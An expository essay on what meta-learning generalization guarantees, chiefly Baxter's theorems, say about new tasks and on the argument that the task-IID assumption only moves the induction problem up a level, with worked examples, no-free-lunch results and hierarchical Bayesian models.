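# Meta-learning guarantees and tasks unlike those seen in training

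## What a meta-learning guarantee says about a new task

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is machine learning in which a system uses many learning problems to choose the starting assumptions, or the learning procedure, for the next one. A program that has learnt to recognise a few hundred written characters may need only a handful of samples to learn another, because the earlier characters have taught it to disregard slant and thickness of line. Since the 1990s theorists have proved that a system that does well on enough training problems will probably do well on new ones, provided that the new problems come at random from the same source as the old. Much of this theory builds on the work of Jonathan Baxter, a computer scientist then at the Australian National University, especially the model in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), which first appeared in 2000. Ordinary guarantees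 assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, and they fail when the data change. Critics object that meta-learning guarantees make the same assumption about problems. To judge this objection, one needs to know what the theorems assume and conclude, and most of the ideas already appear in the theory of a single learning problem.

### Learning one task

The theory models a task, meaning one learning problem, as a probability distribution P over pairs of an input and its correct output. For a spam filter, the inputs are messages, the outputs are the labels "spam" and "wanted", and P determines how often each message appears with each label. The learner receives a training set of m such pairs and returns a predictor h, a rule that assigns an output to every input. A loss function scores each prediction, here between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question, the loss is 0 for a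 right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training error, êr(h), is the average loss of h on the training set. The true error, er_P(h), is its average loss over the whole distribution P. Users care about the true error, but they can't compute it because P is unknown.

What connects the two numbers is the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, or IID: each one is a separate draw from the same fixed P, and so is each future case on which the predictor has to work. Under that assumption the training set is a fair sample of the future, and one can calculate how misleading a fair sample is likely to be. The basic tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the general form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. For the average of m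 losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

Pr[ er_P(h) − êr(h) ≥ ε ] ≤ exp(−2mε²)

for any margin ε above zero. (A limit on deviations in both directions costs a factor of 2 on the right.) Take 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.05. The exponent is −5, so the chance that the true error exceeds the observed error by five percentage points or more is at most 0.7%. One can also fix the chance of being wrong, usually written δ, and solve for the margin, which comes out as √(ln(1/δ)/2m). With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 that is just under 0.04.

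The predictor in this inequality has to be a fixed one, in the sense that nobody used the m examples to choose it. Learning violates that condition, since a learner picks its predictor by looking at the training set, and a learner that searches through enough candidates will find one that fits by luck. The remedy is a limit that holds for every candidate at once, at a price that grows with the richness of the set of candidates, which theorists call the hypothesis space H. For yes/no problems the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the predictors in H can produce every possible pattern of answers. The standard theorem, as Baxter states it, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

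er_P(h) ≤ êr(h) + √[ (32/m) · (d log(2em/d) + log(4/δ)) ].

A theorem of this form is a generalization bound, which limits, with a stated probability, how far true error can exceed training error. Even with 100,000 examples, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.19. It is this large because the bound must hold for the worst distribution P and the worst choice of h, and real learners usually do better.

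The bound limits the gap between training error and true error, but not the size of either. If H contains no good predictor, the training error will be high, and the theorem then implies that the true error is high too. Inductive bias is everything that makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well, and in this model it comes entirely from the choice of H.

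Suppose a small firm trains its spam filter on a year of its own English-language mail, measures an error of 2%, and then opens an office in Lisbon. Half the messages are now in Portuguese, and the filter throws out customers' orders. This doesn't refute Hoeffding's inequality, which no longer applies because the new messages come from a different distribution. The 2% is still correct for mail like the firm's earlier mail. A difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one met in use is called distribution shift. The inequality can't be used to predict it, because the training set is the same whether or not the firm opens the Lisbon office.

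### From many examples to many tasks

An expert usually picks the hypothesis space by hand, for example by deciding which features of an image a classifier may use. Baxter asked how a learner could pick it from data instead. One task is not enough, since the best hypothesis space for a single task contains only the answer. He therefore also assumed that the learner's tasks come from an environment of related tasks, defined as a probability distribution Q over tasks. Each draw from Q is itself a distribution P, with its own inputs and correct outputs.

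His running example is handwritten character recognition. "Distinguish A from all other characters" is one task, "distinguish B from all other characters" is another, and Q assigns its probability to tasks of this type. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts from an image helps with all of them, so it is a bias that suits the whole environment. A learner might discover this bias by training on many characters, whereas training on one character would mostly yield techniques specific to that character.

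The learner's data come from sampling twice. It receives n tasks, P_1 to P_n, each an independent draw from Q, and then m examples from each of those tasks, again independent draws. In place of one hypothesis space it starts with a family of them. Each member of the family might, for instance, be the set of all simple classifiers that use one particular set of image features, with different members using different features. The learner's job is to return one member H, and the quality of H is

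er_Q(H) = the average, over tasks P drawn from Q, of the lowest true error er_P(h) that any h in H reaches.

The error of H is the lowest error that any predictor in H would achieve on a task, averaged over all possible tasks weighted by Q. It is small only if H contains a good solution to nearly every task that Q is likely to produce. The learner cannot compute this error, but it can compute an empirical counterpart, êr(H), by finding the lowest training error that any predictor in H reaches on each of the n training sets and averaging the n results. This estimate tends to be too low because the best fit to a small training set is partly luck, which is one reason why m has to be large as well as n.

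Baxter's Theorem 2 ties the two together. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If

n ≥ max{ (256/ε²) · log(8C₁/δ), 64/ε² } and m ≥ max{ (256/(nε²)) · log(8C₂/δ), 64/ε² },

then with probability at least 1 − δ every H in the family satisfies

er_Q(H) ≤ êr(H) + ε.

C₁ and C₂ are capacities, which play the role that the VC dimension played above. Each counts how many representatives are needed so that every function in a certain set is close to at least one of them. For C₁, the set contains one function for each H in the family, which maps a task to the lowest error that H allows on it, so C₁ measures how differently the members of the family can behave across tasks. For C₂, each function in the set is the average loss of n predictors that all come from one H. The probability 1 − δ accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative tasks as well as unrepresentative examples. The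 theorem holds for any Q, even one unknown to the learner, so long as the training tasks are drawn independently from Q and the new task is also drawn from Q.

For one fixed H, the step from training tasks to new tasks uses Hoeffding's inequality again, with the number of tasks n in place of m. The lowest error that H allows on a random task is a random number between 0 and 1, so the average of these errors over n independent tasks is close to er_Q(H). If one knew those lowest errors exactly, about 150 tasks would be enough to estimate er_Q(H) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. At the same tolerance and confidence, Theorem 2 requires some 130,000 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each, even when the family contains a single hypothesis space and there is nothing to choose. In *Learning Model Bias*, a short paper from the mid-1990s, Baxter (2019) calls a related bound very large and expects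 real learners to do better than it.

When a neural network with W adjustable weights computes k features, the number of tasks must grow roughly in proportion to W, and the number of examples needed per task grows roughly as k + W/n, where n is the number of tasks. With 10,000 feature weights and 10 features, and ignoring constants, one task studied alone needs about 10,000 examples, while 100 tasks studied together need about 110 each, because the examples from every task help to find good features.

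Baxter's Theorem 4 bounds a learner's error on the same n tasks it trained on, and the bound does not depend on Q. The n tasks can be chosen in any way, even by an adversary, because the only random draws are the examples within each task. The task-IID assumption, that the tasks are IID draws from a common environment, is needed only when the claim concerns a task outside the training set.

In *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter tested the model in a case where Q was known exactly. The inputs were strings of ten bits with between one and four ones, and the tasks were the 14 non-constant yes/no functions that depend only on the number of ones. He drew training functions uniformly from the 14, with replacement, and trained one network on all of them through a shared internal representation. With one training function, the network learnt that function perfectly, but its representation did not separate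 strings with two, three and four ones, because the function did not require it. With 13 draws, the representation separated all four groups. The network's average error over the environment fell steadily as the number of training tasks rose, as the theory predicts. The environment is so small, though, that 13 draws will typically include eight or nine of the 14 functions.

The better-known demonstration uses Japanese characters. According to Baxter's summary, a distance measure between images was trained on 400 characters, then used unchanged to learn 2,600 that the system had not seen. In *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, Baxter and Bartlett describe using 90,918 scanned images of 3,018 machine-printed Kanji. They trained network features on classifiers for 400 of the characters, then gave each test image the label of the nearest training image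 in feature space. The error over all 3,018 characters was 7.5%, compared with 4.8% for a system that a specialist group had tailored by hand to the same data. They chose Japanese because English has so few letters that a sufficient sample of tasks would probably have been the whole alphabet, leaving no new letters for testing.

That is an impressive result for a distance measure learnt from raw images, but Baxter and Bartlett describe the 2,618 remaining characters as ones that the system had treated as a single character during training. Telling them apart was therefore a new task, though images of those characters were not wholly new to the system. All 3,018 characters also came from one database of printed Kanji. The experiment confirms that features carry over to further tasks from the same environment, but it did not test anything beyond that.

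The theorem has two more limits. A small er_Q(H) means that H contains a good predictor for a typical new task, but finding that predictor still takes examples of the new task, and Baxter's Theorem 3 covers how many. And as with the single-task bound, nothing ensures that er_Q(H) is small. That depends on the family the designer supplied, which Baxter calls the learner's hyper-bias. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview chapter he wrote in the 1990s, Baxter (2020) gives the example of a learner that looks for a small set of useful features in an environment where no small set exists. Any set it finds will work badly. He concedes that some guesswork remains, but the guess can be much weaker, since it is easier to suppose that good features exist than to name them.

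### An average, and the tasks it hides

The quantity that Theorem 2 bounds is an average over tasks, and Baxter points out that a good average does not rule out very bad performance on some of them. What one can do is limit how common the bad ones are. The tool is Markov's inequality: if a quantity that is never negative has average A, then the probability that it reaches γ or more is at most A/γ. Applied to tasks,

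Pr[ the best error in H on a random task is at least γ ] ≤ er_Q(H)/γ.

Suppose that er_Q(H) is 0.05, and call a task a failure if even the best predictor in H gets it wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin on a balanced yes/no question. Then failures make up at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of the environment, because if more than a tenth of tasks had an error of 0.5 or above, those tasks alone would push the average over 0.05. The share can be exactly 10%, since the average is 0.05 when one task in ten has an error of 0.5 and the others have zero. The limit is weaker for lower error thresholds. Up to 20% of tasks could have an error of 0.25 or more, and every task could have an error of 0.05.

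The guarantee covers a share of tasks, with each task weighted by its probability under Q, and does not identify which tasks make up the failing tenth. Someone who cares about one particular task, or who will meet tasks in different proportions, needs a further calculation, and sometimes no such calculation is possible.

### What "new" can mean

A "new task" for a meta-learned system can mean quite different things. The mildest is an unseen task, which was absent from training but is drawn from the same environment by the same random process, such as another Kanji from the same database. Baxter built the theorem for this case. For a single random draw of this kind, the expected best error is at most êr(H) + ε, and the Markov limit bounds the chance that the error is much higher.

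The guarantee also gives little assurance about tasks that are rare under Q. Suppose tasks of some kind, perhaps characters in an archaic script, have total probability q. They contribute q times their own average error to er_Q(H), and this contribution cannot exceed er_Q(H), so their average error is at most er_Q(H)/q. If er_Q(H) is 0.05, a kind that makes up half the environment can have an average error of at most 0.1. For a kind that makes up 5% or less, the limit is 1 or higher, so the system could fail on every such task and the theorem would still hold.

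Other tasks have probability zero under Q and are called off-support tasks here. Baxter writes that if the learner works in a face-recognition environment, the distribution over tasks "will have its support restricted to face recognition type problems". Telling two spoken words apart is then an off-support task. Such tasks contribute nothing to er_Q(H), so the error on every speech task could be raised to 1 without changing any quantity in Theorem 2. The theorem does not imply failure on speech tasks either. The same features might work there, but the theorem would not explain why.

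Most later bounds keep the same sampling assumption, that the training tasks and the new task are drawn independently from one environment. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) and *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) both make this assumption. The first measures how far the learner moves from a prior weighting of hypotheses, and the second measures how much the learner's output reveals about its training data. One exception is *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which bounds the error under a changed environment.

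In practice, hardly anyone can write Q down, so it is hard to tell a rare task from one outside Q's support. A kind of task that makes up one draw in a thousand will be missing from a sample of 1,000 training tasks about 37% of the time. Its absence from training is therefore weak evidence that Q excludes it, and the training tasks alone cannot show whether the theorem covers an unfamiliar task.

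## Why the assumption is said to move the problem up a level

Critics say that meta-learning theory has only moved the problem up a level, from examples to tasks. How serious this objection is depends on how it is stated. The version below is the strongest because it takes Baxter's theorems as proved and doesn't depend on new tasks usually being unlike those seen in training.

1. A guarantee about cases that a learner has not seen holds on the condition that they come from the same source as the cases it has seen.
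2. In meta-learning the cases are tasks. A guarantee about a new task therefore holds on the condition that it comes from the same environment as the training tasks.
3. Whatever the training tasks were, some possible world would have produced exactly those tasks and then a next task on which the system does badly. The training tasks therefore cannot establish that the condition holds.
4. A learner could study many environments and learn how they vary. A guarantee about a new environment would then hold on the condition that it comes from the same source as the environments already studied. The data cannot establish this either, for the same reason, and so on for every further level.
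5. Any actual system has a finite number of levels.

Conclusion: every such guarantee rests on a condition at its top level that the system's own data cannot establish.

### Where the proof uses IID tasks

Take one hypothesis space H that nobody chose by looking at the training tasks. Write Z_i for the lowest error that H allows on training task i, suppose for simplicity that these errors are known exactly, and write μ for er_Q(H), their average over the environment. The aim is to limit the chance that the observed average of Z_1 to Z_n falls short of μ by ε or more. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

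Pr[ μ − average of Z_i ≥ ε ] ≤ e^(−snε) · E[ e^(s(μ−Z_1)) × … × e^(s(μ−Z_n)) ],

where E stands for the expected value. If the tasks are independent, the expected value of this product equals the product of the n separate expected values. If every task comes from Q, each μ − Z_i averages zero, and a lemma of Hoeffding's then limits each factor to e^(s²/8). Setting s = 4ε turns the right-hand side into exp(−2nε²), which is Hoeffding's inequality with tasks in place of examples. The independent draws of tasks play the same part in the longer proof of Baxter's theorem.

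The last step relates μ to the next task and uses no inequality. That task also comes from Q, so its expected error is μ.

Each use of the assumption can fail separately. Suppose a company picks one client at random and takes all 1,000 training tasks from that client. Each task on its own is a fair draw from the tasks of all clients, but the tasks are not independent, and for predicting a new client they are closer to one draw than to 1,000. If the tasks are independent but come from different distributions, the calculation still works for the average of their expected errors, but that average describes only the past tasks and has no link to the next one. If only the last step fails, because the next task comes from a different distribution, everything proved about μ remains correct, but μ no longer describes the next task.

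### Two environments with the same training tasks

A small change to Baxter's ten-bit experiment shows how this can happen without being detectable in the data. The inputs are all 1,024 strings of ten bits, each equally likely. In world A, every task is a yes/no question whose answer depends only on how many ones the string contains, and the tasks are drawn independently from one environment. In world B, the first n tasks come from that same environment, but later tasks come from a second one, and the next task is to say whether the first bit is a one.

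A good meta-learner that trains on the n tasks will settle on the set H of all rules that depend only on the number of ones. In world A, H contains a perfect rule for the next task. In world B, the best rule in H must predict the first bit from the number of ones. If the string has j ones, the first bit is a one with probability j/10, so the best prediction is wrong with probability j/10 or 1 − j/10, whichever is smaller. This averages about 38% over all strings. A learner that had never seen the training tasks and considered the ten bits one at a time would need only a handful of examples to learn the task in world B.

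The training data have the same probability distribution in worlds A and B, so any procedure that takes those data as input, including any statistical test of the task-IID assumption, will give the same answers with the same probabilities in both. Collecting more tasks doesn't help, since for every n there is a world that changes after n tasks. The construction needs only a task that H handles badly, and one always exists if H is restrictive enough to be a useful bias. With a hundred examples of the new task, it becomes obvious that no rule in H fits, but by then the guarantee has already failed. With very few examples, some rule in H may fit them by luck.

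World B breaks the assumption by design, so consider instead two environments that both satisfy it. The first is Q, as before. The second, Q′, produces the same tasks 99.9% of the time and a first-bit question the other 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 training tasks from Q′ has no first-bit questions with probability 0.999^1000, the 37% given earlier, and the learner then can't tell from the sample that the environment was Q′. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one first-bit question, the learner needs 2,995 tasks, and a single instance may not be enough to change its bias. If the rare kind makes up one task in a million, 1,000 training tasks miss it 99.9% of the time.

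The guarantee still holds here. First-bit questions can raise er_Q(H) by at most 0.001, although a system handling a million tasks would meet about a thousand of them. A run of 1,000 tasks without a first-bit question implies, with 95% confidence, that such questions make up less than 0.3% of the environment. But this limit also depends on IID sampling. In world B, the same run gives the same limit even though the next task is a first-bit question.

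### Whether another level helps

If environments change, a developer could collect data from several of them and learn how they differ. Suppose the developer has data from 10 environments, with 100 tasks in each and 1,000 examples of each task, and uses them to test a finished system that was not tuned on them. The system's average error is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of √(ln 20/(2N)) for N independent units. What counts as a unit depends on what the developer wants to claim.

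| Claim about | Independent units | N | 95% margin | Limit on expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more examples of the same 1,000 tasks | examples | 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 5.1% |
| new tasks from the same 10 environments | tasks | 1,000 | 0.039 | 8.9% |
| a new environment | environments | 10 | 0.39 | 44% |
| a new source of environments | worlds | 1 | 1.22 | none |

The calculation treats the units at each level as IID and ignores the small extra error from judging each task on 1,000 examples. Even with these simplifications, a million examples support a strong claim about old tasks but almost none about a new environment. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose with so few units, but an exact calculation also gives a weak result. If the system had passed in all ten environments, the 95% upper limit on the share of environments in which it fails would still be 26%.

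To reduce the margin for a new environment to 0.039, the developer needs 1,000 environments, which means 100 million examples if each environment stays the same size. Each level groups the units below it, so the top level always has the fewest units. Developers can collect environments from only one history, so the last row of the table never has more than one unit.

Some proposed systems have more than two levels. *High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation* (Mguni, 2025) describes a stack of neural networks in which each network shapes the learning of the one below. In an example about differential equations, the bottom network solves a single equation. The network above it learns to produce solvers that adapt quickly when the equation's parameters change, and a third network generalises across families of equations from fields such as physics and biology. The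 upper networks also generate practice tasks. A generator earns a high score when its task is similar to a familiar one but much harder for the network below, or when its task is very different from a familiar one but about as hard.

Mguni hopes that such a system will generalise beyond its training distribution, and invented tasks may well widen what it can do. But the procedure takes as inputs the number of levels and a probability distribution over tasks for every level, including the top, and training at the top level minimises an average over draws from that level's distribution. A penalty keeps the invented tasks plausible, but the standard of plausibility comes from outside the generator, either from known structure, such as smoothness or physical laws, or from a network that learns to tell real tasks from invented ones. In a second example, the top level learns that smooth polynomials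 generalise better and generates smooth polynomials for practice. If the next real task is a function with a sudden jump, that practice is unlikely to help much.

More levels also mean more choices for the designer. In *Learning with Limited Samples*, a monograph for engineers, Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022) describe meta-learning as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model on one task, and the outer loop adjusts the settings of that training, such as its starting point, so that it works well across tasks. The designer chooses which settings to adjust and how, and these choices form a "meta-inductive bias". They write that there is "no end to this nesting of inductive biases", but they don't mean this as an objection, since moving the bias to the outer loop may make training more efficient. Their remark is about the designer's choices, while the regress argument is about where future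 tasks come from, but adding a level requires both new choices and a new assumption about the source of tasks. They also warn of meta-overfitting, in which the outer bias is too broad and the tasks too few, so the learnt settings fit the training tasks and fail on new ones. This becomes more likely when there are fewer units at the top level.

### No free lunch for tasks

The construction with worlds A and B shows that a bad next task is always possible. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, go further and count the possibilities. They begin with a single problem in which an unknown rule assigns each number from 0 to 18 a number from the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with remainders taken after division by 19,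 fits the three observations equally well and sends 0 to 9. In total, 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0.

This is an instance of a no-free-lunch theorem, a result that no learner beats another when all possible problems count equally. Suppose there are u possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of r inputs. Then k^(u−r) rules fit what it has seen, because each unseen input can have any of the k labels, regardless of the others. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves k^(u−r−1) rules, whichever label is chosen.

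Generalization bounds don't settle the choice either. They favor small hypothesis spaces, and the rule "x goes to x" belongs to the space of straight-line rules, which has 361 members. But the cubic rule also belongs to a space with 361 members, made up of all the rules that start with x³ − 4x². The learner will do badly if it picks one space and the true rule comes from the other.

One reply is that people have met many problems before, and straight lines turned up far more often than cubics with odd coefficients. This reply appeals to meta-learning, which is the subject of Corollary 2 of Ebtekar and colleagues, "Meta-No Free Lunch". The corollary concerns sequences of N problems, each of them a rule that assigns one of k labels to each of u inputs. After a learner has seen the first r rules completely, k^((N−r)u) sequences fit what it has seen. For each of the k^u possible next rules, exactly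 k^((N−r−1)u) of those sequences continue with it.

The proof treats the whole sequence as one larger learning problem. It numbers the k^u possible rules, so that a sequence of problems becomes a single function whose input is a position in the sequence and whose label is the number of the rule at that position. This function has N possible inputs and k^u possible labels, and the learner has seen r of the inputs. Applying the count for a single problem, with N in place of u and k^u in place of k, gives the two numbers in the corollary.

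The smallest interesting case has two inputs, 0 and 1, two labels, also 0 and 1, and three problems. A rule assigns a label to each input, so there are four possible rules and 4³ = 64 possible sequences of three rules. Suppose the label equalled the input in each of the first two problems. Four sequences remain, one for each possible third rule. The table compares a learner that predicts the same rule again with one that predicts the reverse.

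| Third rule: label of 0, label of 1 | Mistakes if the learner expects 0, 1 | Mistakes if the learner expects 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Each of the other two guesses also gives four mistakes in total. Seeing part of the third problem doesn't help, because if the learner finds out that 0 has label 0, two sequences remain, and they give 1 different labels.

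None of this contradicts Baxter's theorem. Counting all 64 sequences equally assumes that each problem is drawn independently and uniformly from the four rules, which is itself a task environment where the task-IID assumption holds. In such an environment, with more than a few inputs, a small hypothesis space does badly on almost every task, so its training errors will nearly always be high. A thousand training tasks that all fit a small space would be extremely unlikely, and even if that happened, the next task would be just as unpredictable.

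Suppose instead that the learner assumes only that all three problems come from one environment, and that it treats every possible environment as equally plausible beforehand. After two problems in which the label equalled the input, the probability that the third follows the same rule is 1/2, and the probability of each other rule is 1/6. Under the equal count, each rule had probability 1/4. The two earlier problems are the same in both calculations. They are evidence about the third because of the assumption that one fixed environment produced all three, which the learner had to supply.

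Evolution can't supply the needed bias from nothing, because selection can only strengthen a bias that already exists. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each of which carries one fixed rule for the numbers 0 to 18. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose rule returns that number unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

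The conclusion that all learners tie depends on the equal count, which many theorists reject as a description of the actual world. Some results in the same family don't need it. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, separates theorems that need a weighting of the possible problems from "absolute" ones that don't, and takes the prediction of endless sequences of 0s and 1s as the test case. If each digit stands for one of two kinds of task, such a sequence is a history of tasks. For any method of predicting the next digit, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what the method predicts. The method is wrong at every step, but if it is a computer program, a second program could generate the same sequence and so predict it perfectly. Belot credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with the conclusion that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine, because for each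 machine one can build another that learns everything the first does and more.

Each method also succeeds on relatively few sequences, if success means making only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the method's predictions match the rest of the sequence, so a finite opening stretch determines every sequence on which the method succeeds. Finite stretches can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many infinite sequences for any such list. Each method therefore fails on infinitely more sequences than it succeeds on, regardless of which sequences are likely.

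### The older form of the problem

Ebtekar and colleagues trace these theorems back to David Hume, who discussed induction in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argued that every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because the argument that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far relies on the same assumption. The task-IID assumption is a precise special case, in which future tasks resemble past tasks in the sense of coming from one distribution. The reply that past problems show which biases work is circular in the same way as the appeal to experience, and Ebtekar and colleagues hold that this is true of any defence of a bias by its empirical success. They instead favour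 predictors that short programs can compute from the information already available.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) states the regress for quantitative work in general. Every analysis works within a frame, meaning a finite choice of variables, categories and conditions. Any procedure for checking whether the frame is adequate needs its own finite list of what to check and what counts as adequate, so it is another frame with the same weakness. The paper is a review and proves no new theorem, and its author reports that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, generated the prose. It adds to the argument about IID tasks through the philosopher Nelson Goodman's observation in the 1950s that "the future resembles the past" is incomplete until one has decided in which respects. In meta-learning, someone makes this kind of decision before any sampling starts, by choosing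 what counts as one task and which tasks belong together. In the table of margins, treating the ten environments as one gives a margin of 0.039 for the same data that otherwise give 0.39.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument doesn't show that a meta-learned system will fail on its next task, or even that it is likely to. Worlds A and B are both possible, and the construction doesn't give either a probability. To conclude that B is more likely, a critic has to assume something about where the next task comes from, which is the kind of assumption the critic objected to. Counting all problems equally is one such assumption. Under it, a meta-learned system performs at chance on new tasks, but so does every other method of prediction, including those used to design bridges and predict tides.

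The claim that data cannot establish the condition has an exception when the condition holds by design. If someone shuffles a complete list of 3,018 characters, trains a system on the first 400 and tests it on later ones, the shuffling ensures that the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. The regress matters when nobody controls how tasks are drawn, which is usually the case once a system is in use.

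Data can be evidence against the assumption, though they can't establish it. If a system's error averages 5% over the first 800 training tasks and 40% over the last 200, the tasks were almost certainly not IID draws from one environment, and a developer who looked at them in order would notice. A developer who has looked for such changes and found none has more reason to rely on the guarantee than one who never looked, though how much more depends on how likely a sudden change was to begin with.

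Finally, the regress applies to every inference that goes beyond its data, so it can't be a reason to prefer ordinary learning to meta-learning. Each rests on a different unproved condition. In a given case, it may be much easier to believe that all the tasks come from one environment than that all the examples come from one distribution. If so, moving the assumption up a level is an improvement.

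## The case that the higher-level assumption is weaker

One assumption is weaker than another if the second implies the first but not the other way round. By this definition, only part of what meta-learning assumes is weaker. An engineer who chooses a classifier's features by hand needs those features to suit the coming tasks, whereas a developer who lets a meta-learner choose them needs only Baxter's weaker assumption that good features exist. But the developer also needs the coming tasks to resemble the training tasks, which the engineer, who used no training tasks, does not. Anyone who regards meta-learning as progress therefore has to argue that weakening the first assumption is worth adding the second.

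### Unequal odds

In their 2005 workshop paper *Towards a Justification of Meta-learning*, Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost argued that the higher-level assumption is weaker, in reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. They distinguished two assumptions, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). The weak assumption of machine learning is that the process that presents people with learning problems makes some more probable than others. The strong assumption is that people also know this distribution, "at least to a useful approximation". On his blog, Giraud-Carrier (2008) connects the strong assumption with the computer scientist John Rice's remark that people develop most algorithms for a particular class of problems without ever defining the class.

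The weak assumption is enough to make some learners better than others. Giraud-Carrier's tutorial *Metalearning* (2008) illustrates this with the 256 yes/no functions of three binary inputs. After a learner has seen the labels for six of the eight possible input combinations, four functions still fit. If all four are equally probable, any guess about the two missing labels has a one in four chance of getting both right. If the process that presents problems instead produces one of the four 70% of the time, a learner that guesses that function is right 70% of the time.

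The tutorial compares three ways of finding such a learner. Cross-validation compares candidate learners on a held-back part of the training set. It can't find the right learner in this example because the six known labels are the same under all four functions, so it always picks the same candidate. Designing the learner by hand in effect assumes that the tasks that arise will mostly be the ones the designer cares about. Meta-learning estimates the distribution of tasks from past tasks, and needs only a way to collect them. Giraud-Carrier calls meta-learning's assumptions "considerably more natural" than the hand designer's.

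The weak assumption doesn't favour any particular learner. A process that produces one of the four functions 70% of the time is non-uniform, but so is a process that prefers a different one, and the best guess under one is the opposite of the best guess under the other. David Wolpert, who proved the early no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, accepted that the real distribution is non-uniform but, according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, replied that as many distributions favour learner A over learner B as the reverse. Past tasks can show which distribution is the real one only if the same process keeps producing tasks in the same proportions, which is the task-IID assumption again. Liu and Guyon (2021) make this assumption explicitly in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, which studies how to recommend algorithms for new tasks. They also assume that the distribution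 is perfectly known, as it would be after a very large number of tasks.

Provost seems to have recognised this. In *Do you believe in induction?*, a blog summary of a talk he gave on the subject, the writer grants that doing well on the last 100 learning problems may be no evidence of doing well on the next one, and compares the belief that it is with the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Giraud-Carrier's tutorial concedes that few real classification tasks are documented and available, and that nobody has characterised what real-life tasks have in common. He says the usual practice of testing algorithms on standard collections of data sets implicitly favours the view that the tasks likely to occur form a well-defined set.

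So the argument replaces a claim about which tasks are common with a claim that whatever makes them common will persist. The second claim is often easier to justify. A hospital may not know which features of its scans matter but still have good reason to think that next month's diagnostic questions will be much like last month's.

### Goodman's bags

Hierarchical Bayesian models express the same proposal in explicit probabilities, so one can calculate how much of a bias comes from data. The statistician I. J. Good was writing about them by 1980. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum used them in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007) to explain how children acquire biases, such as expecting objects with the same name to have the same shape.

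A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In a hierarchical model, the prior for one task comes from a more general hypothesis, and the evidence can also raise or lower the weight of that general hypothesis.

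In 1955, Nelson Goodman gave the example of a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags, finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones, and then draws one black marble from a new bag. One marble is normally poor evidence about a whole bag, but here most people would conclude that the rest are black too, because they believe that every bag in the stack has a single colour. Goodman called this belief an overhypothesis. In meta-learning terms, each bag is a task, each marble is an example, and the overhypothesis is an inductive bias learnt from earlier tasks.

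The simplest model of this has two overhypotheses. Under U, each bag's marbles are all black or all white, with equal chance. Under M, every bag is half black and half white. Suppose the learner draws three marbles from each bag, and the bags are so large that the draws don't change the mixture. The three marbles always match under U, but match with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 under M. Each bag whose three marbles match therefore multiplies the odds of U against M by 4, and n such bags multiply them by 4ⁿ.

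Now one black marble comes out of a new bag. Both overhypotheses gave this a probability of 1/2, so the odds stay where they were, and the probability that the bag's next marble is also black is

P(U) × 1 + P(M) × 1/2 = (1 + P(U))/2.

The table gives this probability for three learners who begin with very different opinions of U.

| Earlier bags, all matching | U starts at 1/2 | U starts at 1/100 | U starts at 1/1,000,000 |
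|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 95.6% | 50.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 75.6% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.95% |

After 15 bags the three learners practically agree. A learner that starts U at one in a million needs about ten extra bags, because 4¹⁰ is about a million, and that number doesn't grow as more bags arrive. If U starts at exactly zero, no number of bags will raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

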